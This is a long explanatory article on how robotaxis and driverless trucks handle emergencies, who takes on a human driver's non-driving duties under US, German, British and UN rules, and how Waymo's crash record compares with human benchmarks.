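Drivers escaping a disaster often have to do things that would normally be reckless. When the Camp Fire reached Paradise, California, in November 2018, people drove through smoke so thick that morning looked like night, with flames on both sides of the road. Some left the official route when it jammed or burned. Police reversed lanes so that traffic could leave on both sides of the road, and drivers picked up strangers escaping on foot.

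The fire killed 85 people, some of them in or near their cars. Drivers can choose a road that the fire has cut off, crash in the smoke or run out of fuel in a jam. Many households take two cars, which fills the road faster. In the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles in January 2025, people stuck in traffic abandoned their cars and fled on foot, and a bulldozer had to push the cars aside so fire engines could get through.

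Little is known about how a driverless fleet would perform in such an evacuation, because nobody appears to have published a realistic test. The closest evidence is from the blackout, the floods and the fireworks, when cars stopped at dark junctions, in water and in gridlock. A wildfire can knock out traffic signals, cause gridlock and damage mobile networks at once.

Thick smoke scatters the light that cameras and lidar depend on. Radar works much better in smoke but gives a coarser picture, so a car might detect a lorry ahead without being able to find the edge of the road. If smoke is outside the design domain, the car should make a minimal risk manoeuvre and stop, which could be fatal if a fire is approaching. A person who can't see the road might also crash, so it isn't obvious who would do better. But a person can weigh the danger of crashing against the danger of burning, which is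 impossible for a system that responds only to what its sensors can detect.

A stopped car also endangers the people behind it. Engineering professor Missy Cummings estimates that the average blockage takes about 20 minutes to clear, according to GSMinfo. If a single lane out of town carries 1,200 vehicles an hour and nobody can get past, a blockage of that length holds up 400 vehicles.

A company can avoid this by withdrawing its cars early, as Waymo did before the November storms. But residents without cars may depend on those robotaxis and would lose them just when they needed to leave. Robotaxis also go where a dispatch system sends them, so they can't choose to stop for a family on the pavement as a taxi driver can.

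Driverless cars could also help in an evacuation. An operator could send empty cars to people who can't drive, spread them over several routes and bring them back for a second trip. There would be no driver to panic, and a shared fleet could leave fewer abandoned cars. These are only possibilities, and they depend on planning done before the fire. San Francisco wants the state to require companies to plan how they would get their cars off evacuation routes, and cites the 1906 earthquake, which set off fires across the city.

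### "Default roadside assistance"

San Francisco officials object to their crews becoming the last fallback. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, told the March hearing that first responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo's cars. A firefighter who moves a robotaxi is briefly unavailable for other work, and each call to the company takes up a dispatcher's time.

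Firefighters can often get a human driver to move a car by shouting through the window. When a robotaxi is in the way, according to SFMTA, the crew has to try hand signals first and, if those fail, speak to the company through a microphone on the outside of the car. If remote staff can't move it either, the company may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away.

The problem also arises outside disasters. According to GSMinfo, bus drivers in San Francisco have recorded more than 100 awkward encounters with Waymos, and the emergency department logs dozens of incidents a month. Police in Austin have learned to knock on the window of an empty car to make it call for support. One officer there said the cars don't always cause problems, but when they do, they are much harder to deal with than a human driver.

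Waymo agrees that cities shouldn't have to clear its cars. In a statement quoted by Futurism, it said that first responders had asked for a way to move the cars themselves, but that it did "not seek to make it the default". It says it prefers its cars to leave the lane on their own. At the hearing, its incident manager, Sam Cooper, took "full responsibility" for the poor communication, but pointed to the 1,000 local first responders who had taken its online training. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood replied that Waymo seemed to expect crews to keep doing roadside assistance and was merely offering to train them better.

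Waymo's own staff and contractors retrieved far more of its robotaxis than firefighters and police did, even by the city's count. But counting retrievals understates the burden, because it leaves out an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late and the hours that dispatchers spent on the phone. The city admits that its records can't separate all the effects of the robotaxis from those of the blackout, and most of that day's emergency calls did not involve the robotaxis.

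### Preparing for the next emergency

Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of requests. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, so the cars have enough context to cross dark signals with fewer checks. Staff also get an alert when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. In the example with one-minute answers, 70 agents could handle the work if requests fell from ten an hour to four, whereas answering all ten would take 146 agents.

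The drawback is that fewer junctions get a second check. If the checks had caught one dangerous decision in every 1,000 crossings, a hypothetical rate, dropping them altogether would have led to about seven dangerous decisions at the 7,000 signals crossed that Saturday. The added risk may still be worth taking if the alternative is hundreds of blocked junctions. The bigger limitation is that a blackout setting works only for blackouts, and the next emergency may be of a different kind.

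Reserve staff are more adaptable, because people can answer questions that no programmer anticipated. But they would have to log in within minutes, and they can't help a car that has lost its connection. Waymo said at the hearing that it could add remote agents when demand rises, but didn't say how many extra staff it had hired. Another idea raised at the hearing was to pay workers from companies such as DoorDash, a delivery service, to help stalled cars on the spot. These workers wouldn't depend on a video link, but they would have to get through the same traffic.

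The city wants its "avoid the area" notices to go straight into Waymo's software, so that cars stay away from a fire without a phone call. Cooper would not commit to this at the hearing. On Grant Avenue, dispatchers had already sent two notices when they called about a car that was still blocking the way. A notice can keep new cars out, but a car already there needs instructions on where to go and must be able to get there. Whether companies must obey such notices is a legal question.

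Manual controls work when both the software and the network fail. But each car needs a trained person to operate them, so they are more practical for clearing one blocked street than a hundred. They also require a steering wheel and pedals. If manufacturers remove these, a crew may have to tow or push the car.

Companies can pause service before a forecast storm but not before an earthquake. Koopman suggested in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans, with requirements that increase with fleet size, and to have companies test their plans in exercises with local agencies. A drill with the phone lines overloaded and the mobile network switched off would show how much of a company's plan depends on people it couldn't reach under those conditions.

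In July 2026, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking first responders (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Lurie, who had welcomed Waymo to the city's car-free Market Street a year earlier, joined him at a fire station for the announcement.

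## Who takes on the driver's other duties

Traffic law has long assumed that someone in the vehicle can get out, answer questions, accept a ticket and carry a warning sign down the road. An automated driving system (ADS) takes over only the driving task, so these other duties fall to companies, remote staff, passengers and anyone nearby. A firefighter who has to move a stalled robotaxi, for example, is doing a job the law normally gives the driver.

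| What people expect of a driver | Who or what does it in a driverless vehicle | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after a crash, call for help and help the injured | The ADS stops, and remote staff call an ambulance | First aid, unless a passenger or passer-by gives it |
| Obey the police | The ADS reads signals, and remote staff talk to officers | A person to question or order out of the way |
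| Receive a fine | The company, where the law allows it | Points on a personal licence |
| Warn traffic around a broken-down vehicle | Hazard lights, and beacons on some trucks | A warning further back along the road |
| Notice a sick or threatened passenger | Cabin cameras, a help button and remote staff | Someone who is always there |
| Help a disabled passenger | A companion or a human-driven vehicle | A pair of hands |

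California law requires a driver in an injury crash to stop and give reasonable assistance, which can include arranging transport to a doctor. Waymo and its car did much of this after the car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. By the company's account, the child got up and walked to the pavement, Waymo called the emergency services, and the car pulled over and stayed until police released it. A child who was bleeding heavily would have needed someone at the scene to stop the bleeding. In a city there are usually people nearby who can do that, but a driverless truck on an empty highway at night may be the only other vehicle at the scene.

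### Warning triangles for trucks without drivers

When truck drivers in the United States stop on a highway or its shoulder, other than for traffic, they must put out three reflective triangles or similar devices within 10 minutes. One goes about 10 feet from the truck, and the other two go about 100 feet (30 metres) away, one in each direction. A driverless truck has nobody on board to do this, which was a serious obstacle for Aurora, whose driverless trucks carry freight in Texas.

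In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The federal truck safety regulator, FMCSA, refused in December 2024. According to FreightWaves' *Regulators deny roadside warning exemption for autonomous trucks*, the agency worried that a driver approaching from behind might see the back of the trailer before the beacons.

Aurora sued, then dropped the case in 2025 when the agency granted it a temporary waiver. A later waiver ran for three months from 10 April and also suspended a rule that truck lamps must burn steadily (FMCSA letter, 2026). On 7 October 2026 the agency granted a five-year exemption, which other operators of Level 4 trucks can use if they notify the agency and meet its conditions, according to Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026).

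| | Triangles | Beacons under the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Position | On the road, up to 100 feet from the truck | High on the cab |
| Power | None needed | Needs a backup supply |
| Person walking beside traffic | Yes | No |
| How it can fail | The driver is hurt or misplaces them, or something knocks them over | The lights fail, or the truck is on its side |

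The agency had studies in which motorists braked or changed lanes further from a truck with beacons than from one with triangles. It also had results from 34 Aurora trucks. According to Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los* (2026), they drove more than 500,000 miles between October 2025 and January 2026 without a beacon failure or a crash while the beacons were on. But the beacons were on for less than ten hours in total. Even if vehicles hit stopped trucks once per 100 hours of beacon use, the chance of no crash in ten hours would be 90 percent.

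The studies are therefore the better evidence, but they may not cover every road. At 65 mph, a triangle 100 feet behind the truck gives a driver coming round a blind bend about one second of extra warning. Beacons on the cab, roughly 65 feet ahead of the trailer's rear, could come into view more than a second and a half later than the triangle. On a straight road at night, though, a flashing light high on the cab may be visible much sooner than a triangle on the ground.

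The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers, raised concerns about how beacons would work on bends and hills, in bad weather and when a truck overturns. The agency replied that triangles fail too and that it had no data showing beacons fail more often, but it didn't claim to have data showing they fail less often. The exemption should produce data because operators must report relevant crashes within five days and file annual reports, according to *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026).

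Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight by van in areas where Aurora's trucks run, is still challenging the earlier waivers in court, arguing that the beacons put him in danger. On 5 October a federal appeals court refused to suspend the waiver while it considers the case, and that same day he asked it to reconsider. Aurora had 109 driverless trucks in April and expects 200 by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. Aurora's chief executive talks of tens of thousands by 2030.

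### Alone in the back seat

In December 2024 a Waymo car taking a passenger to the airport in Phoenix kept circling a car park while he asked a support worker on the phone to stop it. The delay was short, but he had no control over the car and the support worker couldn't immediately stop it. A few months earlier in San Francisco, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed where it was because it will not drive at people.

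A taxi driver might have reversed, sounded the horn or told the men to leave, although confronting them could also have made things worse. The caution that protects pedestrians also lets anyone hold a robotaxi in place. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). California's utilities regulator, which licenses the passenger services, requires companies to plan for hostile people around the car, but these plans still rely on remote staff, who cannot step between the passenger and an attacker.

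Remote care can also work well. In December 2025 a woman gave birth in a Waymo on the way to a San Francisco hospital. The company said its staff had noticed unusual activity in the cabin, called her and alerted the emergency services, and that the car arrived at the hospital before the emergency services could reach it. According to Kröger and Brettin, European Union rules require cameras that show the passenger area if a remote operator is part of the safety design. These cameras help only if software or a person notices that something is wrong.

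For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 robotaxi passengers in China and took 22 rides themselves. On one ride, the car became so slow that the researcher panicked and wanted to get out. She could not see an emergency button but eventually found a phone icon on the screen. A remote safety driver then stopped the car, but nobody explained afterwards what had happened.

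The researchers then deliberately looked for safety equipment. One company's cars had an SOS button above the front passenger seat, where it was easy to miss, and they found no mention of it in the car. In another case, a safety video told passengers to press a button to release the door, but a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice, and a frightened passenger may not have time to find out which is right.

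Passengers also missed the small favours a driver can do. One chose a drop-off point in the app and found 200 metres of guardrail there. He could not ask the car to go a little further, so he had to walk along the road beside moving traffic. Another pointed out that a driver can lift a heavy suitcase into the boot.

Many of the same people liked having no driver. They mentioned drivers who smoked, swore, took detours or wouldn't stop talking, and some felt safer because there was less risk of a quarrel. For some passengers, then, removing the driver removes a danger as well as a source of help. The study can't show how common these experiences are, and all its interviewees were between 19 and 29.

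Older and disabled passengers may depend on the driver much more than others do. American rules forbid taxi companies from refusing to help stow a wheelchair, but a robotaxi has nobody to lift it. In some cities, Waymo's app has offered wheelchair-accessible vans with human drivers. Blind passengers, however, may gain from automation, since human drivers sometimes illegally refuse to carry guide dogs.

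### California's rules for first responders

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket. State law tied tickets to a person's driving licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance".

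The officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers. The company must pass it to the state's DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may depend on the company to report its own violation. The state assembly's paper also points out that the notice carries no set penalty. Philip Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company anyway, and that what matters is what happens after the notice.

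Other rules respond more directly to the problems of the December 2025 blackout. Remote staff must now answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds and know the situation of the car involved. During the blackout, dispatchers' 31 calls to Waymo took more than two and a half hours in total. If staff had met the 30-second limit, dispatchers would have waited at most 15 and a half minutes.

In California, local emergency officials can also electronically order robotaxis to leave an area. The company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave, and other robotaxis must stay out, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The two-minute limit doesn't cover the time the cars take to leave.

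Companies must now report cars that become immobilised in a traffic lane, including how long they were stuck and whether they blocked an emergency vehicle. Previously, the DMV learned of such cases mostly from the news and social media. A car counts as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Nearly all of Waymo's long stops in the blackout ended when the car moved off by itself, so those stops would not have met the definition.

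Remote assistants must hold a driving licence, but it can be a foreign one. A remote driver of a heavy truck can drive at most 11 hours in a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit. In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, state senator Dave Cortese asked, "If you don't have a driver in the car, where is the nearest human?" He has proposed limiting how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor.

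### Texas, Germany, Britain and the UN

Texas first dealt with these duties in a 2017 law, which made the owner of the automated driving system the "operator" for traffic violations, so police there could ticket someone years before police in California could. The law also required the vehicle, or any human operator, to carry out a driver's duties after a crash, though a vehicle cannot give first aid. A 2025 law requires companies to obtain state authorisation for commercial driverless service. The new rules came after robotaxis blocked first responders, and they cover licensing, emergency response plans and fleet oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

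Germany gives some of the driver's duties to a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*), who can switch off the automated system from outside and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. If the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers at once and take the steps needed to protect traffic. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company running it, must make sure that somebody complies with traffic rules that don't concern driving. Of the five systems, Germany's assigns the driver's other duties most directly, although the supervisor may be far from the vehicle.

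Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, some automated vehicles carry a "user-in-charge", a person who sits where they could take control. While the system is driving, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, but keeps other duties, such as having insurance. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems. These could include a sick passenger or a flat tyre, but the details depend on later regulations.

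The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 mainly covers how manufacturers demonstrate and monitor safety. Countries still have to decide who helps an injured person or receives a fine. A separate treaty, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, has long required every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since 2022, an amendment has let an automated system meet that requirement if it complies with national law. This removes a legal obstacle but does not reassign the driver's other duties.

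| | Who answers for the vehicle | Duties beyond driving | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Manufacturer with a state permit | Answer emergency calls, clear emergency areas, pass on violation notices | Main new duties in force since July |
| Texas | Authorised company | Prepare an emergency response plan | State licensing introduced in 2026 |
| Germany | Manufacturer, keeper and technical supervisor | Contact passengers and protect traffic after a stop | Law in force since 2021, detailed rules since 2022 |
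| United Kingdom | Authorised company, plus a user-in-charge or licensed operator | Respond to problems during a journey | Passed in 2024, with the full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| UN regulation | Manufacturer | Monitor and report on safety in use | Adopted, but not yet in force |

### No wheel and no pedals

These systems work better if somebody who reaches a stranded vehicle can drive it away, as firefighters can with most Waymo cars. Kröger and Brettin point out that in Switzerland, only a driver on the spot may move a stopped vehicle if its automated system can't. Even a skilled driver can't move a vehicle that has no steering wheel or pedals.

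Robotaxis of this kind are already on American roads. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and its passengers sit facing each other. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but federal standards are often written for vehicles with a human driver, and a vehicle that doesn't meet them needs an exemption. Such an exemption normally lasts two years and covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox received its approval in the summer of 2026, according to Techdirt's *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026).

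Tesla put its Cybercab, which also has no wheel or pedals, into service in Austin without going through that process, and NHTSA is investigating. Techdirt, a blog openly hostile to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency. She called the company's decision to ignore the process "gobsmacking". The investigation does not itself show that Tesla broke the rules. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the agency usually checks compliance only after the vehicles are on the road.

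NHTSA is also rewriting the standards so that fewer vehicles need exemptions. Besides its proposal on brake pedals, it announced plans in 2025 to revise rules on gear selection, windscreen wipers and lighting. There is little reason to require wipers in a vehicle with no human driver. But an exemption also caps the number of vehicles and lets the agency attach conditions, such as a way for emergency crews to move them. A vehicle that meets the revised standards needs no exemption, so neither safeguard applies unless the agency writes something similar into the standards.

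California could not easily fill that gap, because federal law generally prevents states from setting their own design standards where a federal one exists. According to Inside Global Tech, the state can require companies to explain how to remove a vehicle from the road and to support training for first responders. Manufacturers could also provide a plug-in hand controller or let remote staff drive the vehicle at walking pace. A hand controller doesn't need a network, but somebody has to bring it to the vehicle.

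### Can a company carry a personal duty?

A company is better able than most drivers to pay for harm. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to show that it can pay damages for deaths, injuries and property damage through insurance, a bond or its own funds. If a fault caused the harm, the company can also repair it in every car it runs.

Traffic law has other purposes, though. A driver who keeps breaking the rules loses the right to drive, a driver who leaves an injured person in the road can go to prison, and a driver who speeds also risks their own safety. A company cannot go to prison or be hurt in a crash. Its passengers can be hurt, but they have no say in how the car drives.

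A company can lose its permit, but one permit covers thousands of cars. American drivers average about 13,500 miles a year, so a fleet that covers 6 million miles a week drives about as much as 23,000 people. California can treat a driver as negligent after four points in a year, and an ordinary moving violation adds one point. That limit would be too strict for a whole fleet, because the company could lose its permit after four violations in 312 million miles, and too lenient if applied at the same rate per mile, because the company could commit more than 90,000 violations a year.

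The old California rules made this worse, because the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It did so to Cruise and to Pony.ai, a Chinese-American developer. When Cruise's cars were blocking streets and emergency crews in August 2023, the agency thought a suspension too drastic and negotiated a voluntary halving of the fleet. It can now order such a cut itself, restrict the roads, weather or hours in which a company's cars drive, or require a person in the car. The DMV can therefore match the penalty to a company's mistakes much better than when it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

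Defenders of corporate responsibility can also point out that officials can restrict a company faster than courts can punish a driver. After the Tempe crash in March 2018, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing within eight days. The safety driver's criminal case lasted until July 2023, when she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways six days after three cars entered a closure near Burlingame. A court would have needed much longer to ban one careless driver, and that ban would not have affected other drivers.

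But in the Tempe case, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, although the federal investigation had criticised its safety culture as well as the driver. Only the driver, an Uber employee, faced criminal punishment. Fast action against a company protects people from further crashes but does less to hold the responsible managers to account.

Under British law, a company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from regulators or gives them false information. The individual it has named as responsible for that information may also be guilty. If the offence leads to a death or serious injury, the sentence can be up to 14 years in prison. This gives the named individual a personal reason to tell the truth about how the cars drive, even though nobody at the company has to take the blame for a particular driving decision.

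Permits and bans also depend on what information regulators have. California's DMV now collects data on crashes, immobilised cars, system failures and, during testing, hard braking. These data would probably not include a case where strangers surrounded a car and the passenger waited ten minutes for help, as long as the car eventually drove away.

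## Whether roads are safer without the driver

Crashes are the easiest part of road safety to compare, because police record those of human drivers and American companies must report those of their automated vehicles. Waymo's cars have a much better crash record than the people driving around them. It is harder to weigh the crashes they avoid against harm that crash records leave out, such as a delayed ambulance.

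### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes crash figures for the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The table compares the number of crashes Waymo's cars had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The confidence intervals include random variation in Waymo's counts but not uncertainty in the human crash rate.

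| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |

The first row is the least certain because it is based on three crashes. Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report. Three more confirmed cases would double the count, though the reduction would still be about 90 percent.

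The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. But they had 88 rear-end injury crashes, nearly half of all their injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. In most rear-end crashes, the other vehicle runs into the Waymo. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) warned that automated cars would keep having collisions they could not avoid as long as they shared the road with human drivers.

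The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by a team led by Waymo's own researchers. In their first comparison, over 7.1 million miles, they found 80 percent fewer injury crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and 11 crash types in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, and found the largest reduction at intersections. The overall reduction has barely changed since the first comparison, while the mileage has grown 38-fold.

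### Building a human benchmark

To estimate how often people crash, Waymo's researchers count the passenger vehicles in police-reported crashes in the counties where its cars operate, leaving out freeways. They divide that count by the miles people drove on those roads, then give more weight to the districts where the robotaxis drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile. They also raise the injury rate by 47 percent, because NHTSA estimates that about 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

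Researchers comparing robotaxis with human drivers count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each driver crashed after 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashed after 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as the drivers if researchers compared it with the rate of one crash per 200 miles, even though it had done no worse.

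Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 1,024 expected injury crashes would fall to about 700, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74 percent fewer. The choice of streets used to calculate the human crash rate can matter more. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, the insurers' research institute, used whole urban areas for their human rates and did not correct for unreported crashes.

| Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | The same without the correction | IIHS researchers' rate |
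|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction accounts for nearly all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark without the correction is still 3.6 times as high as the IIHS researchers' rate. The researchers' area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city, where people probably crash more often. But Waymo also reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90 percent, in San Francisco, so its overall result depends partly on this benchmark.

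A comparison that is deliberately harsh on Waymo gives a lower limit for its safety advantage. At the IIHS researchers' rates for human drivers, Waymo's mileage in these four areas would be expected to produce about 370 injury crashes. Waymo had about 175, or 53 percent fewer, even though its count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported and its cars drove on busier streets.

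The benchmark still doesn't adjust for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so this may make Waymo look worse than it should if its cars do an unusual amount of night driving. Neither Waymo's figures nor the benchmark's include much driving in snow. Both also exclude freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes in 2026, so the favourable rates don't measure how safely the cars drive there.

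### What outside researchers found

The IIHS researchers used companies' crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Because those reports include minor scrapes that drivers wouldn't normally report to the police, the researchers read the account of each crash and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported. This left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is 60 to 75 percent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, with an interval of 68 to 89 percent.

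Estimates for less common types of crashes are much less certain. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 percent higher than the human rate, but this came from only three crashes, and the data fit anything from 62 percent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. In its larger and more recent data, Waymo counts nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

The study's judgements are independent, but they rest on mileage supplied by Waymo and crash accounts written by the companies. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort such accounts and compared the results with the tick-box fields on the same forms. In 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury, the written account left out the injury and the model classified the crash as too minor to report. Of 26 crashes in which the points of contact showed the automated vehicle hitting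 the other party, the model identified only seven as such. It tended to follow the company's framing even when instructed to use only the contact points.

Companies must report every injury crash and can face heavy penalties for a false report, but the rule doesn't guarantee complete reports. NHTSA imposed a consent order on Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

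#### Empty cars and newer cars

Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study were empty when they crashed. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers its injury rate even if it drives no better than a human. Jang estimated that this accounts for about 42 percent of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in how often a crash causes an injury. Waymo's airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes did. Empty cars don't explain that drop, because airbags deploy in them too.

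Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car on the road, and newer cars have better safety equipment. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo tested whether this explains the difference by comparing liability claims, which other people make when they hold a driver responsible for damage or injury. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 86 and 90 percent fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, although Waymo also helped write this study.

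### Cruise, Tesla and the Chinese fleets

Waymo's results don't show that driverless cars in general are safe. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared robotaxis with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Both companies had permits to operate there without a driver.

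No such comparison is possible for most other American companies, which have to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Jang therefore compared types of crash instead of rates. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of crashes among driverless vehicles than among human drivers. But a company's vehicles could have a low share of these crashes and still crash too often. The analysis also mostly describes Waymo, which accounted for 79 to nearly 100 percent of the driverless crashes, depending on whether cars with a remote operator count as driverless.

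Tesla's best-known safety figures concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which needs a driver, so they measure the system and its supervisor together and can't show how safe the cars would be without a driver. Tesla executives have cited figures to claim that the system is up to ten times safer than human drivers. According to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), researchers told Reuters that Tesla had counted its own crashes in which airbags deployed, but compared them with a national rate that includes much milder crashes. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older than the average Tesla.

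Nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of the Chinese fleets' crash rates with matched human crash rates. The stoppage in Wuhan doesn't show how often the cars crash, and neither does a fleet's size or number of rides.

### Why deaths are harder to judge

Waymo includes deaths in its figures for serious crashes but doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars had none in 50 million miles. But human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, and would have roughly a one in three chance of having none.

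If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash, its true rate is, with 95 percent confidence, below about 3/*n* per mile, because a fleet with that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of driving *n* miles without one. For 50 million miles, the limit is 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate in the study.

About 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the death rate is 1.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 244 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. In 2016, the research organisation RAND estimated that testing would take hundreds of millions of miles, which The Gradient called impractical in 2021. Waymo has since driven more than 244 million miles.

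However, the rule assumes no fatal crashes, and Waymo doesn't meet that condition if crashes count regardless of fault. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Each fatal crash raises the number of miles needed.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to beat the US death rate | Miles needed to beat the human rate in the IIHS study |
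|---|---|---|
| 0 | 244 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 386 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 512 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 631 million | 352 million |

The last column is the fairer test for Waymo because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets, while the national rate counts people killed on all roads. Waymo would narrowly pass this test with one fatal crash in 271.3 million miles and narrowly fail with two.

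Smaller improvements take much longer to prove. A fleet whose true death rate was 20 percent below the national rate would need to drive about 4.4 billion miles to have a 50 percent chance of showing that its rate was any lower. At 6 million miles a week, that would take 14 years, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

Simulations can provide evidence sooner. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results show that the software can avoid known kinds of fatal crash, but reconstructions of human crashes can't include a new kind that only an automated car would cause.

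### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It had just dropped off a passenger there. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary account.

Five cars were queuing in the opposite direction. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

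Waymo said its car had slowed to below 6 mph when it hit her, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. Waymo calls this driver NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict".

If both cars brake at 8 m/s² from 17 mph, the claim implies that the robotaxi started braking about a quarter of a second before the model driver would have. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner, and the difference matters because a car at 14 mph has more than five times as much kinetic energy as one at 6 mph.

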